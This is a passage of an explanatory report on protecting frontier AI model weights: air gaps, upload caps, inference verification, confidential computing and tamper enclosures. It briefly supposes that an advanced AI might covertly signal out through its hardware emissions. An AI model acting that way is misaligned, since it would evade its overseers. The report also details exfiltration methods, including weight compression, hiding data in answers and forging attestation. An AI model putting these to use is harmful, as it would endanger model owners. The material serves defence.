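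One reason for this second layer is that the AI itself might send secret messages by varying its computer's emissions, which Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model could do. They have not settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, so a planner who orders the strictest version may pay for more shielding than the site needs. Leaving shielding out would be a worse mistake, because it is hard to add later. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, the usual data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals, so a converted commercial building will probably lack it.

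Some of the building rules do more to protect know-how than weights. Soundproof walls, for example, help keep spies from overhearing ideas. Thiergart and colleagues would let the operator choose which of the intelligence agencies' rules to adopt, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the loss of algorithmic insights. They would also let a company's own security chief certify the building, but they doubt that self-certification gives much assurance. A government already has inspectors for such rooms who are independent of the project.

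### The network inside the walls

An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside. Thiergart and colleagues air-gap the entire network on which researchers write code, train models and use them. Nobody on it can open a public web page, and no outside customer can send a question to a model.

This network contains the weight enclaves, the only places where computers may use the protected weights. Each enclave is in a single building. Its machines handle training, inference, and any research that requires looking at the weights, and they run only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, so copying out the weights would take too long to be practical. The rest of the network is less strict, and researchers can run unreviewed code there on machines with limited privileges. An attacker who breaks into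 this outer part still has to get into an enclave to reach the weights.

The outer network can extend to other sites, even an office in San Francisco, if each meets the building rules. Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, which scramble it before it leaves the building. The encryptors come from different manufacturers, in line with an NSA policy called the Rule of Two, so that a flaw in one still leaves the data encrypted by the other. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in each device, and the flaws are independent, the chance of getting through both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

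Two encryption devices from different manufacturers may not be independent, because both manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same encryption method. A mathematical weakness in a shared method would affect both devices. Given the NSA's December 2026 warning about new discoveries in cryptography, a planner should want the devices to use different methods as well. A government can also use encryptors that the NSA has certified for classified data, which Thiergart and colleagues rate above commercial ones.

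Once encrypted traffic from a weight enclave leaves the Red Zone, its cables still need hardened conduit with alarms. The usual American rules for secure rooms require this only for unencrypted data. Such conduit is practical between neighbouring buildings but much less so across a continent. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a capable state, even with several encryptors in a row. They forbid direct network connections between enclaves at different sites, and any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

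### What isolation costs the researchers

The rule about drives causes the most trouble for training. A developer that can't find enough power in one place can spread a training run over several data centres. Each site processes its own share of the training data and calculates how every weight should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next round. For the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, each site's result is 2 terabytes, as large as the model itself.

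Ordinary training combines results after every round, and a round may take only seconds. A courier can carry 2 terabytes in a case of drives, but can't make a delivery every few seconds. At one delivery a day, a run of 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. The sites could instead do many rounds on their own between deliveries. With 500 rounds per delivery, the run would need 200 deliveries, or about six and a half months. Researchers have trained smaller models in roughly this way, but the sites' versions of the model diverge more the longer they work apart, and it isn't clear how well the method would work for a frontier model. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training spread over several sites may be infeasible under their rules. They make one suggestion, which they call speculative, to use daily deliveries for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

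A government that follows these rules will therefore probably train each model at one very large site. That strengthens the case for a remote base with its own power station, but it also means that one missile or one sabotaged substation could stop the project. If the government spends heavily on air defence and spare generators, part of that spending is a cost of keeping the weights off long-distance networks.

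Isolation also slows everyday work. On an ordinary cluster, an engineer whose training run crashes can log in, change a line of code and restart it. Inside a weight enclave, interactive coding is forbidden, so the engineer has to send the change through testing and signing first. A ten-minute repair could take half a day, and a large training run needs many repairs. AI models could check the code faster, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write inputs to fool an AI reviewer. The less restricted outer network reduces these delays, because researchers can develop most ideas there and take only finished code into the enclave.

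### A simpler site for a finished model

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre avoids most of these drawbacks because nobody does research there. It protects the finished model in three main ways.

Partitioning divides the system into separate parts with very few connections between them, so that breaking into the part that receives questions does not give access to the weights. The connections use data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. A simple kind is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. A site that answers questions needs one path in and another out, so diodes cannot stop all data from leaving, but they keep an attacker from using the outgoing line to send commands in. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a program or circuit does what its specification requires. RAND applies them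 to the rules for passing data between the parts and to other critical components, and wants everything designed for this one purpose, down to the circuits, with as few features as possible. Engineers can rarely prove much about a general-purpose operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, but a small device with one job is simple enough to verify. A proof covers only what is in the specification, so it would not reveal a bribed guard or a signal leaking from a cable.

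RAND considers the technology proven but urges operators to begin with detailed design and prototypes. This suggests that the parts exist, but that someone still has to build a complete site and let testers attack it. A secure training site has larger unsolved problems. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether suitable chips will be available in time or how to detect malicious training data reliably.

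A sealed inference site, like Venado, protects only its own copy of the model. To get the full benefit, a government has to train the model in a weight enclave, carry the weights to the inference site on encrypted drives, and deliver every new version the same way.

### What NIST's draft adds

The American standards agency, NIST, has begun writing guidance for AI data centres in general. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computers into four zones. The computing zone trains and runs models, the storage zone holds data and weights, and the access zone deals with users and outside systems. Administrators use the management zone to configure and monitor the other three.

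SL5 planning concentrates on the weights, but an attacker may find it easier to go through the management zone. Servers commonly contain a small extra computer that lets administrators restart or reprogram them remotely. Anyone who controls the network of these devices may control the whole cluster, and the Foundation for American Innovation advises treating that network as one of the most sensitive on the site. The foundation also warns about checkpoints, which are portable copies of the weights that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. An operator who guards only the finished model may leave dozens of nearly finished ones on a less secure storage system.

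Guo and Tomlinson assume a much more open site than Thiergart and colleagues do. Their access zone answers outside requests and fetches outside data, although they note that some high-security centres can limit gateway speeds and that some data may need an air gap. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a separate project. NIST guidelines don't apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of them approve. For a secret government project, their draft is mainly a checklist for the computers inside the site.

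### How air gaps have failed

The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in June 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the computers controlling the centrifuges had no internet connection. The worm most likely got in on USB drives, perhaps through the plant's contractors. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until many broke, while the control room still showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

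Stuxnet was sabotage, which is easier than theft in one respect, because the worm didn't have to send anything out. A similar worm at an AI site could damage the cooling system or quietly spoil a training run. The United States had already learned that its own networks were vulnerable in 2008, when someone at an American base in the Middle East plugged an infected USB drive into a military laptop. The worm on it, Agent.BTZ, spread through unclassified and classified networks, and the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months removing it.

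These cases are typical. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious software built to attack air-gapped networks, which spanned about 15 years. All 17 spied on their targets and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Most first infected an internet-connected computer, then copied themselves onto a drive when someone plugged one in. When the drive reached an isolated machine, they collected files there and sent them to the attacker once the drive was back in a connected computer. A few relied on an accomplice at the site to carry the drive. About half could only bring data out, so the attacker had to decide in advance which files to look for.

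Newer cases follow the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a later ESET report that a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times. Park's *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a North Korean campaign that used removable media to pass commands and information between isolated machines.

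All 17 tools in ESET's comparison attacked Windows. Most AI servers run Linux, but a state with a billion-dollar budget can easily write software to attack that too. Removable media are the proven way across an air gap and one of the few with enough capacity for the weights, since one small drive can hold the whole model. The operator can block USB ports on ordinary machines, but Thiergart and colleagues' rules require drives for large transfers between sites, so those drives need to be encrypted, inventoried and accompanied by two people at all times.

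A network described as air-gapped is sometimes still connected to others. Investigators at Sygnia found that a Chinese group had spent nearly ten years in the network of an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, including an isolated section. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, calls that section air-gapped. But Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers maintained access to critical network for a decade* reports that the intruders began with internet-facing systems in 2016. If they reached that section from there over the network, it was never air-gapped. Engineers add temporary connections for repairs and forget to remove them, so a planner should have someone check for such links regularly instead of trusting the network diagram.

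### What still has to cross the gap

Even a site with a perfect air gap must bring in software updates, including fixes for newly discovered security flaws, and each update gives an attacker a chance to insert malicious code. Isolation also makes updates awkward to install, so staff may postpone them and leave a known flaw open for months.

Spare parts also have to cross the air gap. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so replacements arrive constantly. A spy who can't get into the building may be able to tamper with a part before it is delivered. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* urges the US government to find out where data-centre components come from and to discourage buying them from China, because of the risk of theft and sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues want operators to inspect critical parts using methods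 such as X-rays and electrical tests. Storing a large stock of inspected parts on site would also help, since a spy can't easily predict which of them will end up next to the weights.

Training data is the largest delivery. It may contain text written to give the model a hidden flaw, or instructions that take effect when the model reads them. Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to wait in a separate staging area until it passes automatic checks, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They admit that the best available checks are not good enough against a capable attacker. An air gap cannot solve this problem, because the operator brings the data in deliberately.

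Finally, staff take what they know across the air gap when they go home every evening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe limits on travel and conversation that would reduce this risk, but they warn that some measures of this kind could take years to prepare.

### Leaks by sound, heat and radio

Malicious software inside an air-gapped computer can also send data without a drive or cable by making the computer emit a signal. Researchers, especially Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, have demonstrated many ways to do this. In *RAMBO* (2024), software made a computer's memory emit radio signals that a nearby receiver could decode at hundreds of bits per second. In *LED-it-GO* (2017), software flickered the hard drive's activity light to send up to 4,000 bits per second. The same paper lists an earlier method that used heat to pass up to 8 bits per hour between computers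 40 centimetres apart. *DiskFiltration* (2016) describes an experiment in which computers exchanged 20 bits per second by sound over 19.7 metres.

At those rates, sending a 256-bit encryption key or the 2-terabyte model would take:

| Signal | Highest published rate | Encryption key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 228 million years |
| Sound | 20 bits per second | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |
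| Radio from memory | Hundreds of bits per second | Under 3 seconds | More than 500 years |
| Drive light | 4,000 bits per second | Under a tenth of a second | 127 years |

These channels are far too slow to carry the weights, even at ten times the published rates. An attacker using a thousand drive lights at once, each with its own receiver, could in theory send the weights in about 46 days, but would need a clear view of a thousand machines in a windowless building that bans cameras.

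Encryption keys and know-how are more realistic targets. The 2 megabytes of training code from the earlier example would take a little over an hour to leak through a drive's activity light. A thief who has received a key by radio has a reason to steal a courier's encrypted drive, since the key may unlock it.

ESET found no confirmed case of spies using such signals and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first, which is sensible for most organisations. But the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators can recover an infected drive, while a radio signal leaves nothing behind. ESET also notes that isolated networks don't report infections to security companies, so outsiders learn of attacks on them late. A site that plans for OC5 should block USB drives first but still pay for shielding.

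*ODINI* (2018) describes using magnetic fields to send data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through ordinary metal much more easily than radio waves do, and the specification for the 100-decibel racks doesn't cover frequencies below 1,000 cycles per second. These fields fade quickly with distance, so the receiver has to be close to the machine. Searching people for hidden devices at the mantrap and limiting access to the server room to those who need it would protect against this method better than thicker walls would.

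## Limiting how fast data can leave

Even an air-gapped site has to send answers to its users, so the weight enclave needs an outgoing line. An attacker who has taken over every computer inside can try to send the model out along it. A physical cap on the line's speed can make that theft very slow while still letting answers through, because the weights fill terabytes and a page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes.

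The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained the idea in detail in Redwood Research's 2024 *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Companies have begun to use it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data among the more than 100 security controls it introduced with Claude Opus 4. It hoped to lower the limits until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed. The cap that Thiergart and colleagues put on their weight enclaves is meant to work even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the attempt.

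### How long a theft would take

The trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a line that carries 1 megabit per second, much slower than ordinary home broadband, sending it would take:

16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds ≈ 185 days

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first, and the operator can lengthen it by choosing a slower line:

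| Model as sent | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 507 years |
| 16 times smaller | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 times smaller | 20 gigabytes | Under 2 days | 5 years |

These are the shortest possible times, since they assume the thief uses the whole line day and night. In practice, the thief has to leave room for real answers, or users will complain.

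The cap has to be in the hardware, because an attacker who controls a server can change a software setting but cannot make a device send faster than its circuits allow. Greenblatt also suggests splitting the signal in the outgoing cable so that several independent meters can count the data, with some of the meters made by unusual manufacturing processes so that they don't all share a hidden flaw. The limit must also apply to the enclave's total output. If an enclave has a hundred outgoing lines and each carries 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls them all can send the uncompressed model in under two days.

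### How far a thief can shrink a model

Engineers who compress a model usually want to run it efficiently straight afterwards, so they seldom go below 4 bits per weight. A thief can compress it further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it later by retraining. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further.

They used two small public models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model, restored it, retrained it briefly and then gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

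| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 percentage points. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The retraining that repaired the model used a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of what Alibaba used for the original training. The compressed weights preserved most of what the model had learned, because a model given the same retraining from random weights scored no better than guessing.

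The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at elevenfold compression. But it got only a twentieth as much retraining, so the result doesn't show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one just needed more retraining.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress. They shrank Meta's Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 and found that the restored weights were close to the originals. They did not test whether the restored model could answer questions, and small errors across billions of weights can make a model useless. Sixteenfold compression therefore has good experimental support for one small model, while a hundredfold is an extrapolation. A planner should still allow for hundredfold compression. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, by Brown and Mazeika, already reported the sixteenfold result in 2024, so intelligence agencies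 have had two years to improve on it in secret.

### The odds of finishing before detection

Brown and colleagues also provide a formula for theft from a public AI service. They assume that the thief already controls the server and can read the weights, but cannot get into the building. The thief opens many user accounts and receives the model in pieces, hidden in the answers to those accounts. The number of days this takes is:

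T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model in bits.
- c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so sixteenfold compression means c = 1/16.
- E is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day.
- N is the number of accounts the thief uses each day.
- s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data.

For a model like GPT-4, they assume 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each (28.8 trillion bits), compression to 1/32, 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits, then:

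T = (28.8 trillion × 1/32) ÷ (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 187.5 days

Without compression, the theft would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The type of output matters even more than compression. If each account also receives one picture a day, the time needed to steal the compressed model falls from 187.5 days to under 4, and adding half an hour of speech cuts it to less than 5 hours. A state can therefore greatly slow a thief by allowing only text out of the enclave.

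The thief also has to avoid detection until the last piece arrives. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is (1 − p)^T. With p at 1 percent, the three times for a 1-megabit line give:

| Days needed | Calculation | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 185 | 0.99^185 | 16% |
| 12 | 0.99^12 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.99^2 | 98% |

Compression turns a theft that would probably fail into one that would almost certainly succeed. Better monitoring also matters, because at the 0.1 percent daily chance of detection that Brown and colleagues assume, even the 185-day theft would have an 83 percent chance of success.

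The formula is too simple in two ways. It treats each day as an independent chance to detect the thief, but an alarm that cannot recognise the thief's method one day will probably miss it the next. RAND's finding that most long-running state intrusions last for years before discovery suggests that this is a serious problem. The formula also ignores that a thief who sends more data per day is probably easier to notice, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A planner should rely more on the cap's minimum theft time than on any exact probability of detection. Detection helps only if someone cuts the connection before the theft is complete, so a site with a 12-day minimum can't take two weeks to decide whether to cut it.

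### How low the cap can go

A public service can't set its cap below the amount of text its customers want. Rinberg's *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap that lets all the answers through would then delay a thief by only about a day. Greenblatt had expected the volume of answers to be the main uncertainty, and in 2024 put the chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to attack the building at about 25 percent. Greenblatt put the chance that the limits would be a useful defence, even if they couldn't guarantee this, at about 60 percent.

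The operator can lower the cap by compressing the answers. Computers on both sides of the line run the same small, unimportant model, which predicts each word of an answer, and the enclave sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to shrink real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of the space their tokens would otherwise take. By Rinberg's estimate, this would extend the public service's one day to about ten. Asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly could extend it to twenty, at least for mathematics and programming.

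In a more radical version, the small model drafts an answer outside the enclave, then improves it using ten yes-or-no answers, each a single bit, from the powerful model inside. On the harder tests, this let the small model answer only 7 to 38 percent of the questions that the powerful model could answer and it could not answer alone. The method isn't ready for general use, but a state might accept it for a model too dangerous to use in any other way.

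A state system with few users can work without such tricks. A line of 1 kilobit per second carries 86.4 million bits a day, enough to send ten pages each to 360 analysts. Sending the model over the same line would take five years, even if it were compressed a hundredfold. Compressing the analysts' text to a tenth of its size would let 3,600 of them share the line.

The analysts would notice the slow speed, since one uncompressed page takes 24 seconds to send. If all 360 people asked for a page at once, the last would wait almost two and a half hours. The operator could shorten the queue by allowing short bursts of faster sending while hardware enforces the daily limit, so no more data could leave per day. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and doing data-heavy work there. A scientist could have AI agents run thousands of simulations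 inside and take out only a page of results.

The advantage disappears if the state gives the model to a large part of its armed forces. If 100,000 soldiers each receive ten pages and one picture a day, the line has to carry about 1.2 trillion bits daily. A thief who controlled the whole line could send out the 2-terabyte model in 13 days, or in less than a day if it were compressed sixteenfold. A government that wants both wide use and a low cap on outgoing data should give most users a weaker model, whose theft would do less harm.

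Nobody has published a recommended cap. The SL5 project's *Open Questions* still lists the right caps for different models and threats as unresolved. A sensible starting point is to decide how long the model will stay valuable, then set the cap low enough that stealing it would take longer, even if it were compressed a hundredfold. At that compression, stealing the 2-terabyte model would take three years under a cap of about 1.7 kilobits per second.

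### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide the weights in answers that look normal. The operator can check for this because a model's answers are almost reproducible. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number called a seed. If the operator records the seed, a second computer running the same model can calculate which tokens the first should have picked and flag any that differ as suspicious.

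The check isn't perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest machine sometimes picks a different token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much data a thief could hide in these differences. With Qwen3-30B, a model of 30 billion weights, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the information in the answers, which makes an undetected theft more than 200 times slower. Over the state's 1-megabit line, the theft would take more than six years instead of 12 days.

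Later work has found weaknesses. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that carefully chosen questions can halve the slowdown to about 100 times, which would still leave the thief needing more than three years. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can run after every answer without false alarms piling up. In the 250 answers checked, it missed some thefts that moved only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, sending the 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, or some 13 pages.

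The checking computer needs its own copy of the weights, which the operator has to guard as strictly as the original. The computer also has to be independent, since an attacker who controls both machines can make them agree. Rinberg and Karvonen's team assume an honest checker, records that nobody can alter and no other way for data to get out, and they say the method can't protect a model by itself. Checking takes less computation than generating the answers a second time, because the checker can process a whole answer at once. It can also check a random sample, as long as the thief cannot predict which answers it will choose.

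### Changing or marking the weights

Brown and colleagues tried three ways of changing the model to make theft harder or make it easier to trace. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress. This raised the compressed size by 3 to 10 percent, so a theft that would have taken 12 days would take at most about 13.

Another defense was to keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found a way to realign the pieces. They got a single realigned layer working with little effort, though recovering a whole model was much harder. A planner can rearrange weights to make theft harder but shouldn't count on this to prevent it.

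The most successful method was forensic watermarking, which makes tiny changes to the weights to record when and where the operator made each copy. If a stolen model turns up later, the owner can read the mark to find out which site lost it. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second on one chip. The researchers could still read the whole 128-bit mark after retraining the model, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A thief who compresses the weights sixteenfold throws away much of their fine detail, perhaps including the mark.

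The owner can easily watermark every copy, but a watermark does nothing to slow a theft, and the owner has to get hold of the stolen weights to read it. That may be possible if a criminal sells them or someone posts them online, but a rival state would probably run its copy in a guarded building and keep the file secret. The watermark would then be useful only if a spy or defector brought back part of the file.

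### What a cap cannot stop

A cap protects only large files. At 1 kilobit per second, an encryption key can leave in about a quarter of a second, and the 2 megabytes of training code from the earlier example can leave in four and a half hours. A government that tunes a company's model for its own use may store its changes in an add-on file that is also small enough to leak despite a cap. Rinberg puts such files at 10 to 200 megabytes. A 100-megabyte file would take 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second and about nine days at 1 kilobit per second.

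A degraded copy may also be good enough for a thief. Qwen2-1.5B kept most of its test score when shrunk to 1/28 of its size, and a state that is years behind might prefer a damaged frontier model to its own best one. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which is reasonable because the model's calculation uses every layer. But a few stolen layers could still reveal the architecture or give the thief's engineers a head start on their own model.

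Greenblatt points out that hackers can also secretly use the model on its owner's computers without stealing the weights. The 1-kilobit line could still send them up to 3,600 pages of answers a day. This is less harmful than losing the weights, since the owner can end it by shutting out the intruders, but one page may be enough for a weapon design.

Finally, the cap doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a drive. An employee who takes five minutes to walk out with a 2-terabyte drive moves data at about 53 gigabits per second, roughly 53,000 times the speed of the 1-megabit-per-second line.

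## Protecting the model inside the chips

Encrypting a model's weights prevents an employee who steals a drive from reading them without the key. But a thief who can access the weights while the model is running may not need the key, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them.

### From the drive to the calculation

An AI server contains two kinds of processor. A central processor, called the host, runs the operating system and fetches files. Several AI chips, called accelerators or GPUs, do the multiplications. When the model starts, the host reads the weights from the drives and sends them to the accelerators. The weights then stay in the accelerators' memory for as long as the model runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, describe how much of this path is exposed on an ordinary server, and how much confidential computing covers:

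| Place | Ordinary server with encrypted drives | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Host's memory | Readable | Encrypted |
| Link from host to accelerator | Readable | Encrypted |
| Links within a group of accelerators | Readable | Encrypted |
| Network between racks | Readable | Readable, unless the operator encrypts it separately |
| Accelerator's memory | Readable | Readable, but the chip restricts access |
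| Arithmetic circuits | Readable | Readable |

The data in the accelerator's memory is unencrypted because decrypting it would slow the chip down. A Grace Hopper chip like those in Venado reads its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, so it can go through 100 gigabytes of weights 40 times a second. Decrypting the data at that rate would take several hundred ordinary processor cores, and Jain and colleagues consider the delay prohibitive.

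The lack of built-in protection between racks matters more for training than for running a finished model. Nvidia's newest design, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a rack of 72 accelerators as one group. With only 100 gigabytes per accelerator, the rack could hold 7.2 terabytes, enough for three copies of the trillion-parameter model. A frontier training run needs many racks, so the operator has to encrypt the traffic between them by other means.

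### Who holds the keys

Operators usually encrypt large files with AES, a cipher that uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a 78-digit number. That is too many to guess, so a thief looks for where the key is stored.

A hardware security module is a sealed device that stores keys and uses them internally. Software can send it data to decrypt, but has no command for reading out its master key. The operator encrypts each weight file with its own key, encrypts that key with the master key, and stores the encrypted key beside the file. A thief who copies the whole drive therefore can't decrypt the weights without the master key, which isn't on the drive.

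The operator also needs a backup of the master key, and anyone who holds the whole backup can leak it. Secret sharing solves this by splitting the key among several people. Suppose the key is the number 7. The operator draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the axis. One holder can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and they replace the line with a curve if three or more holders must cooperate.

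If each of five holders has a 2 percent chance of working for a spy, and a key needs any three of them, the chance that the spy controls enough holders is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

That is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single holder. The holders may be less independent than this assumes if they share a manager or a home town. They should also combine their shares inside the security module, because if they assemble the key on a laptop, anyone who has compromised the laptop could steal it.

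Splitting the key protects stored copies and backups. It does little for a running model, because the machine has already received what it needs to unlock the weights.

### How a chip proves which code it runs

Before releasing a key, a security module should check that the machine asking for it runs approved software. Confidential computing provides that check. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a protected area of the processor that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for calculation, even if an attacker controls the operating system. The proof that the area is genuine is called attestation, and typically works like this:

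1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. When the protected area starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the code in it. Changing one character of the code changes the fingerprint.
3. The key server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old proof.
4. The processor signs the random number, the fingerprint and a temporary public key.
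5. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs.
6. If both are correct, the server encrypts the weight key so that only this protected area can unlock it.

Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved program may contain a bug, and an attacker may be able to misuse several approved programs together. The *Security Architecture Overview* of the SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, warns that current accelerators can't stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to get data out. The accelerator could also check the order of operations, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large programs and verify that no combination of those programs can leak the weights. This doesn't require a new chip, but it makes the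 software harder to write.

Accelerators also differ in how much they can protect by themselves. A white paper from Anthropic describes two designs, one in which the accelerator has its own protected area and one in which the host's protected area extends to the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host to isolate their memory and verify their code. The researchers want accelerators that can refuse the host access, so that a thief who takes over the host still can't read the weights.

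Few operators have even the existing protection working smoothly. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18 percent of respondents used confidential computing in production, and 84 percent had difficulty validating attestations. Jain and colleagues put the delay from confidential computing at roughly 10 to 20 percent and say that most inference today runs without this protection. A state can accept a 20 percent delay more easily than a company that sells AI services.

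### What the physical attacks achieved

Confidential computing became popular because it promised to protect a customer's data on someone else's computer. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix showed that someone who can open the machine can defeat this protection. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, used a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing between them. The device cost less than $1,000 in ordinary electronic parts, according to The Hacker News (2025).

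The researchers exploited the way Intel and AMD processors apply AES, not a flaw in AES itself. On these processors, the same data written to the same place in memory always looks the same when encrypted, so an observer can recognise repeated values and, with enough of them, work out a secret. The team recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines. With these keys, they could make an unprotected Nvidia accelerator appear protected, which shows why Blackwell's dependence on the host matters.

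*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes, and that the team forged a proof containing a nonsensical code fingerprint, which Intel's checks accepted at their highest level of trust. Two related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks earlier.

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results but replied that their products were never meant to resist this kind of physical attack. SC Media reported that neither planned to release a fix. Intel's encryption is part of the circuits, so the company can't correct it with a software update.

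Their position is reasonable for a shop's customer database in a guarded commercial building, but it doesn't help a government, whose most dangerous opponents include people who bribe technicians. RAND's weakest attacker could afford the parts but would lack the skill and access.

Guards and mantraps make it harder to attach such a device inside the site. But a spy could buy an identical server, extract its attestation key off-site and use the key to pose as a genuine machine. The operator can block this by keeping a list of the individual processors on the site and releasing the keys that decrypt the model's weights only to those processors, over the internal network. A valid signature from an unlisted processor should set off an alarm.

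### Enclosures that erase keys

A tamper-responding enclosure is a case with a mesh of fine wires in its walls and a battery-powered circuit that monitors the mesh. If someone drills through the mesh or opens the lid, the circuit erases the keys inside. Makers of bank security modules have used such enclosures for decades. Thiergart and colleagues require similar protection for the encryptors between sites, and also want tamper protection for the accelerators' circuits and memory.

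An accelerator is harder to enclose than a bank module. Erasing a 32-byte key takes almost no time but leaves the readable weights in memory, and chilled memory chips can keep their contents for a while after losing power. The enclosure therefore has to overwrite the memory too. At 4 terabytes per second, wiping 100 gigabytes would take a fortieth of a second. A chip drawing 1 kilowatt would use about 25 joules in that time, which a small backup supply inside the case could provide.

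Heat is a bigger problem because coolant pipes have to pass through the mesh without leaving a way in for a probe. Thick power cables have to do the same. Technicians can't open a case to change a faulty part, so they have to remove the whole unit, which the site must then destroy or send to an equally secure workshop.

Vibration or a weak battery can also set off false alarms. If each of 10,000 enclosures had one false alarm every ten years, the site would average nearly three a day. That is tolerable in a large data centre, where hardware fails daily. Recovering takes time, but the operator still has the model because an encrypted copy remains in storage.

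### Hardware that never releases the weights

A more ambitious proposal is a module that accepts encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and has no circuit for sending them out. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from companies, government and other organisations to rank possible work on AI security. A tamper-proof module for weights came eighth in importance, and confidential computing came fourth.

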